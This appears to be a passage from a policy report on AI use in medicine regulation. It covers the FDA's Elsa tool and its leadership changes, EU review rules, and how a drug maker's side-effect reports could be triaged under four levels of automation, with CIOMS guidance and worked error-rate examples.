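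That search tool is at the assistive level, and EU law would make it difficult to give AI a much larger role in final decisions, because EU institutions must give reasons for them. In *Artegodan* (2002), an EU court held that a scientific committee's opinion on a medicine must show a comprehensible link between the evidence and its conclusion. The EU AI Act also applies to EU bodies that use AI, but its list of high-risk uses does not include assessing medicines, so its detailed rules on human oversight would not normally cover an assessor's tools.

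In the European system, experts from two national agencies usually lead the review of a new medicine before a committee with members from every EU country votes. Shared AI tools could weaken the safeguard of having two lead teams. If each team independently overlooked a problem 30 per cent of the time, both would overlook it in 9 per cent of cases. If both relied on the same AI summary and it left the problem out, the second team would add almost no protection. One team could work from the original documents to keep the two reviews independent.

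### What the FDA asks of companies and of itself

The FDA's draft guidance for drug makers makes an obvious standard for its own tools.

| What the draft asks of a company | What the FDA has announced about its own tools |
|---|---|
| The model's role and scope in answering one question | Lists of features and types of task |
| Test results on new data, with confidence intervals | No error rate for Elsa, and an unexplained 98 per cent for redaction |
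| The performance of people and AI together | A statement that experts verify everything |

The FDA tests its models internally. Officials told the conference about REN Bench, an automated system that compares language models' output with the agency's own data. This is a good sign, but outsiders can't judge whether the tools are good enough without the scores and pass marks.

The comparison is a little unfair to the FDA. Its draft exempts companies' operational uses, such as drafting a submission, and much of what Elsa does is similar. The agency also can't publish test questions that contain companies' secrets. But a summary that shapes a reviewer's view of a drug's safety goes beyond operational use, and the FDA could publish error rates without revealing confidential text.

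The FDA has applied different standards in other areas too. It told Purolea that an authorised person had to clear any AI output. Skadden reports that the agency had publicly denied using AI for enforcement, but that officials at a conference acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters about advertising. A person may well clear each of those letters, and the agency could easily say so. In drug safety, FDA officials have told companies that AI can't yet fully replace experts in work on individual case reports, according to Citeline's *AI and Adverse Events*. They were referring to judging whether a drug caused a reaction, which is harder than coding a form, so their caution doesn't contradict the FDA's use of an AI agent for intake.

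The FDA is unusually well placed to produce better evidence because it has decades of finished reviews. It could run Elsa on old applications in which reviewers found serious problems and count how many of those problems Elsa flags. If Elsa flagged 90 of 100, its true detection rate would probably lie between about 82 and 95 per cent. The test should use only unpublished reviews, which Elsa's model is unlikely to have seen in training. The agency could then test reviewers on the same files with and without Elsa.

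### Who governs AI at the FDA

Most of the people who introduced these tools have left. Makary resigned in May 2026, and Walsh and Sridhar Mantha, the acting chief information officer, had also left by July, according to Bilodeau. Kyle Diamantas, who took over as acting commissioner, said AI remained a top priority.

In September, HHS made Jared Seehafer the FDA's first deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*. Seehafer had co-founded and run Enzyme, whose software helps life science firms comply with regulations. The agency now has a senior official who can answer questions about AI, which it lacked over the summer.

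The leadership above that post is still changing. In November, the White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner, Heidi Overton. Diamantas's resignation took effect on 4 December, according to BioSpace's *Sara Brenner to lead FDA again as Diamantas prepares to step down*, and HHS chose Sara Brenner, a former deputy head of the agency, as the next acting commissioner. According to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*, the Senate is increasingly unlikely to confirm a permanent commissioner because Democrats take control in January.

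Less is known about who can stop a tool that performs badly. Citizen Portal's *FDA outlines AI governance* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a February meeting, mentions an internal AI council and an AI policy council, but it is weak evidence for how they work or whether they survived the departures. HHS said Seehafer's job includes both faster AI innovation and an effective regulatory framework. Those aims can conflict when a popular tool makes serious errors. The FDA could reduce the conflict by letting someone outside the technology office, such as a senior reviewer in each centre, see the error rates and suspend a tool.

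## One safety-reporting task at four levels

A drug company has often read a side-effect report and decided how urgent it is before the report reaches the FDA's adverse event agent. Suppose a pharmacist emails the maker of Drug C, an invented medicine, about a 58-year-old man who "went yellow" a week after he started taking it and spent two nights on a hospital ward. The drug's label mentions raised liver enzymes but not jaundice. The company has to decide whether the event is serious and whether it is unexpected. If it is both, the company must report it to the FDA within 15 calendar days of receiving the email.

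The US regulation, 21 CFR 314.80, counts an event as serious if it is life-threatening or causes death, a new or longer hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Other events can also count if, on "appropriate medical judgment", they endanger the patient. An event is unexpected if the current label doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or less specific form. The man's hospital stay makes his case serious, and his jaundice is unexpected because it goes beyond raised enzymes, so his report is urgent. The company doesn't first have to show that Drug C caused the jaundice.

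EU law sets the same 15-day deadline for every serious suspected reaction to a marketed medicine, whether or not the label lists it. Non-serious reactions that occur in the EU have a 90-day deadline. If the software wrongly judged the jaundice to be expected, the company would miss the US deadline but could still meet the European one. If the software overlooked the hospital stay, the company would probably miss both.

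### The cost of each kind of mistake

A missed report is usually worse than a false alarm, because a rare side effect may first appear in only a handful of reports. Software also tends to repeat its errors. If it doesn't recognise "went yellow" as jaundice, it could miss all five reports that would have alerted the company, whereas five people reading separately probably wouldn't miss them all. A false alarm takes up staff time and clutters the regulator's database, but the company can correct or withdraw the report later.

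Suppose the company receives 10,000 reports a year, of which 500 are urgent, and its software classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. The software flags 475 of the urgent reports and misses 25. It also flags 475 reports that aren't urgent, so only half of its flags are right. On a test set with equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent reports, 95 per cent of its flags would be right. CIOMS warns about this effect because developers often add extra examples of rare events to their test sets.

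### What guidance asks for at each level

The US and EU reporting rules don't distinguish between the four levels and apply in full whether a person or software reads the email. The most detailed guidance on AI in this work comes from CIOMS, whose working group included regulators, companies and academics. The group's final report, which isn't binding, came out on 4 December 2025, according to its web page, *Working Group XIV*.

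The FDA's draft guidance for drug makers could cover the task, which is a compliance step, but neither of its worked examples involves safety reports. The EMA's reflection paper makes the company responsible for validating, monitoring and documenting its models. It is also fairly permissive about models that keep learning as they classify side-effect reports.

CIOMS doesn't use this report's four levels, so the table lists each of its recommendations under the level it fits best, followed by what the recommendation leaves open.

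| | Assistive | Approval | Supervised | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Tests on realistic reports; no limit on what the software may overlook | Tests of the person and software together; no pass mark | Regular checks against preset indicators; no sample size | A risk assessment that justifies having no human; no maximum error rate |
| Human review | Staff trained to question the output; no check on what they skip | A high share of cases at first; no limit on cases per reviewer | Fewer checks as confidence grows; no time limit for each check | Other safeguards instead; no list of which are enough |
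| Explanation | Links to the source text; no test of whether they help | The same, with tests of any reasoning the model writes; no standard for passing | Confidence scores that the company has tested; no threshold for alerting a person | Records for reconstructing errors; no storage period for AI logs |
| Changes | Checks aimed at whatever changed; no minimum test | Criteria for reducing review; the company chooses them | More review if performance drops; the company chooses the trigger | A plan for when the system fails; no minimum number of trained staff |

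At the assistive level, the software might highlight "went yellow" and "two nights" and display the liver section of the label, while a safety specialist decides whether the report is urgent. For explanations, CIOMS prefers links like these to a language model's free-form reasoning. But the specialist may overlook text the software doesn't highlight. For example, if the pharmacist mentioned the hospital stay only in a scanned attachment that the software skipped, a busy specialist might not open it. The company could test for this by removing some correct highlights and counting how often specialists still find the passages.

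At the approval level, the software proposes "serious, unexpected, due on 14 March", and nothing happens until the specialist agrees. The closest test in CIOMS's collection of use cases is a pharmaceutical company's trial of GPT-4, which extracted facts from incoming reports and filled in a form. Four experienced professionals processed cases with or without the completed fields. The software saved an estimated 39 per cent of the time, or about 20 minutes per case. It extracted an average of 69.4 facts per case, of which people had to correct 2.4.

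That is an error rate of about 3.5 per cent, but it doesn't show how often the software would have led to the wrong decision. If errors fell evenly across the facts and the decision depended on five of them, about 16 per cent of cases would have at least one error among those five. The real figure could be much lower, since a hospital stay may be easier to extract than a laboratory value. It could also be higher, because the 2.4 corrections exclude errors the professionals missed. The trial scored how closely the output matched the right answers, at 85 to 100 per cent for clinical study reports and 60 to 100 per cent for patient support programme reports. It didn't give a separate miss rate for seriousness.

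There is some evidence on how well AI judges seriousness. CIOMS lists the Swedish Medical Products Agency among the organisations that use AI to sort incoming reports, and cites a 2023 study in which a language model sorted them nearly as well as humans. Both that model and GPT-4 are now old, so current software would probably do better.

A company could also weaken approval by having the specialist approve only the flagged reports. In the example, she would remove the 475 false alarms but never see the 25 missed cases, which would be among the 9,050 reports that the software handled alone. If she had to approve those too, about one in 362 would be urgent. CIOMS points out that people are more likely to overlook errors that rare. If she caught 60 per cent of them, ten urgent reports a year would still be late.

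At the supervised level, the software sends urgent reports to the FDA and files the rest for the company's next periodic report, while a specialist watches and can step in. The deadline helps because she has until day 15 to correct a wrongly filed report. This makes a check on day 5 much more useful than a monthly audit, which would find many of the errors too late. The checks also need to cover a large sample. If specialists checked 200 of the 9,050 unflagged reports in a year, they would have about a 57 per cent chance of finding none of the 25 missed cases.

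At the autonomous level, nobody follows individual reports. CIOMS says that some human oversight is always required, but it allows a process to have no human in or on the loop if a risk assessment and other safeguards support this. The US regulation requires the company to promptly review all the reports it receives. It doesn't specify that a person must do so, though the phrase "appropriate medical judgment" comes closest to requiring one. A company could argue that well-tested software meets that standard, but it would be taking a considerable legal risk, since FDA officials have said that AI can't yet fully replace experts on individual cases.

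Finding duplicate reports, a related step, already runs with very little human checking. CIOMS describes a regulatory agency's system that has screened more than 30 million old reports and handles about 8,000 new ones a day. In an early study, its matching method found 77 per cent of known duplicates in one dataset and only 13 per cent in another, though nearly all the matches it made were right. Later versions did much better, and the system outperformed the agency's existing methods before the agency adopted it. People can't confirm its daily output, and the agency doesn't yet have a solid plan for checking that performance stays high.

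Missing a duplicate does little harm to patients, but a wrong match is more dangerous, especially at a drug company. If software wrongly matched the man in the pharmacist's email to an earlier report, the company might never submit his case.

One possible safeguard is a second model that reads every report, provided the company measures how often both models fail on the same one.

### Accountability and fairness

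The company remains accountable at all four levels. CIOMS assigns responsibility to the organisation that owns and operates the system, and says that AI can't be held accountable. EU law requires the company to have a named, qualified person responsible for drug-safety monitoring, but the US regulation has no equivalent role. In the EU, CIOMS suggests declaring AI components in the master file that describes a company's safety system, where inspectors could easily find them.

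The texts don't settle how to divide responsibility within the company. CIOMS recommends a governance body that names an accountable person for each stage of a system's life. It wants governance to be independent of the business case for the AI, but also wants project managers or sponsors on the body so that oversight gets enough resources. Including them is a reasonable way to secure a budget, but someone who promised to save 20 minutes per case shouldn't decide how many cases a specialist can check in an hour.

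The reporting rules contain no fairness test for AI. CIOMS recommends comparing performance across groups, and gives the example of software that sorts reports less accurately when they come from Asian countries that were rare in its training data. It also suggests changing the patient's sex in a report to see whether the output changes. Drug C's maker could similarly check whether the software recognizes "went yellow" as jaundice as reliably in translated reports as in English ones.

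The GPT-4 trial's assessment skipped this step, marking fairness as "not applicable" because the software only extracted facts and a person checked all of them. But the software could extract less from some patients' reports than from others, and the reviewer might not add what was missing. The lower minimum score for patient support programmes is a reason to check for this, since those patients may differ from people in clinical studies.

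### Four suspected gaps

The first suspected gap, the lack of a shared definition of the levels, is real. CIOMS adopts the European definitions of "in the loop", "on the loop" and "in command", but acknowledges that their boundaries vary between sources and that organisations apply them differently. CIOMS also defines "in the loop" inconsistently. Its summary keeps the draft's definition, a human-machine interaction, while its main text requires only that a person can intervene. Elsewhere it describes a continuum from software that prepares material for a person to near-full automation with quality checks.

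Some texts do define levels of other things. Canada's algorithmic impact assessment, which CIOMS describes, places a government system at one of four impact levels based on 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways to reduce it. The related Canadian directive connects these levels to a human role by requiring a person to make the final decision at the two highest, but it covers federal departments, not drug companies. Burugupalli and colleagues propose a ten-level risk ladder for AI agents that separates advising from acting, but they designed it for clinical development. Singh and colleagues call for shared regulatory definitions, but their scheme sorts AI into systems, processes, platforms and products, which doesn't show who makes a decision.

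The second suspected gap, the lack of a measure of adequate review, is only partly real. CIOMS says that when software supports a human decision, the company should test the two together. It suggests asking whether people can readily spot the software's errors and whether the combined process beats a fully manual one. It also says the people in the test should have the same qualifications as those who will do the work. These are good measures, but CIOMS sets no minimum result and notes that the drug safety field has little experience with such studies.

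To counter automation bias, it suggests planting simulated false positives in a training environment. For Drug C, those would be ordinary reports that the software wrongly called urgent, and catching them mostly saves time. The company should instead mainly plant urgent reports labelled as routine, because those errors delay warnings.

CIOMS does address the third suspected gap, the lack of a rule for moving from approval to supervision. It allows a company to gradually reduce the number, frequency or depth of human checks as confidence grows, using indicators set in advance and expert review of sample outputs. The company should document its criteria for relaxing and tightening review. For example, if the software starts to miss serious cases, people could review everything it calls non-serious until they understand the problem. This approach is much better than the 2024 summit's idea of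 expanding AI as comfort grows, but each company still chooses its own indicators and limits.

At least one company had no apparent plan to end full human review. CIOMS describes a translation tool for side-effect reports that, on an automated score, matched the quality of a human translator within six months. It cut translation work by about 30 per cent in its first language. The company extended the tool to five more languages but kept a human check of every translation. That may well be the right choice, because a translation can get a high automated score even when it leaves out "not".

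A company also has to gather the evidence for reducing review before it reduces it. It can easily measure how many of the software's flags are right by checking the flagged reports, but CIOMS notes that this doesn't show how many urgent reports the software missed. People have to read the unflagged reports to find those. Suppose Drug C's maker wants to be 95 per cent confident that improved software misses fewer than 1 per cent of urgent reports. The software would have to classify 299 urgent reports without a miss, which would take about seven months at 500 a year. If the company reduced review before then, it would lose many of the cases it needed for the test.

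CIOMS also recommends that any change to an AI system go through the same governance as its first release, followed by a period of close observation. It suggests that the FDA's predetermined change control plans for devices might be adapted to drug safety. Neither recommendation makes clear whether a company that reduces the share of human checks but keeps the same software must treat this as a change to the system. It should, because patients whose reports the software misses lose the same protection whether or not the software has changed.

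The fourth suspected gap, on agentic systems, is the widest. An agent for Drug C might read the pharmacist's email, translate it if necessary, look for duplicates, judge how urgent it is and prepare the report. If the specialist approved only the judgement of urgency, the duplicate check would be autonomous, and she would never see a report it removed. Small errors also add up. If each of the five steps were right 99 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the agent would get all five right in about 95 per cent of cases.

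CIOMS mentions that a failure in one agent can spread to others and recommends a plan for such failures, but says little more. Burugupalli and colleagues compared agentic AI with standards and guidance including the draft Annex 22, the EU AI Act and the joint EMA and FDA principles. They found broad agreement on managing risk and keeping records, but no minimum requirements for limiting an agent's autonomy, controlling which tools it can use, securing hand-offs between agents or reconstructing the steps an agent took.

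Their method covers these points, but none of their four worked examples is about side-effect reports. For Drug C, a sensible minimum would be to assign a level to each step and let a person see every report the agent discards as well as those it passes on.

### The case for leaving guidance flexible

CIOMS left out detailed requirements on purpose. Its working group started in 2022, before language models became widespread, and decided that a prescriptive document would soon be out of date. The GPT-4 trial supports that view. If a regulator had set a maximum error rate based on the trial's results, the limit would already be too high for current software. A requirement to check every case could also become outdated as errors become rarer.

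Flexible guidance also lets a company put its effort where mistakes matter most. The limit on missed cases of liver failure should be stricter than the limit on missed duplicates. CIOMS argues that experts shouldn't do work that a machine can do well. A rule that required a specialist to approve every patient's age would waste time she could use to assess the event's seriousness.

These are good reasons not to fix the amount of review or the choice of technology, but weaker reasons to leave the measure of success open. The 15-day deadline is a fixed number, and companies have been able to meet it with paper files, databases and now AI, because it limits the result without prescribing the method. Regulators could require every company to measure the share of urgent reports missed by its whole process, including the people in it, and to show inspectors the result with a confidence interval.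 They could let companies propose their own limits at first and set a common one once they had enough data. The EMA's planned consultation on AI in drug-safety monitoring would be a good opportunity to propose this.
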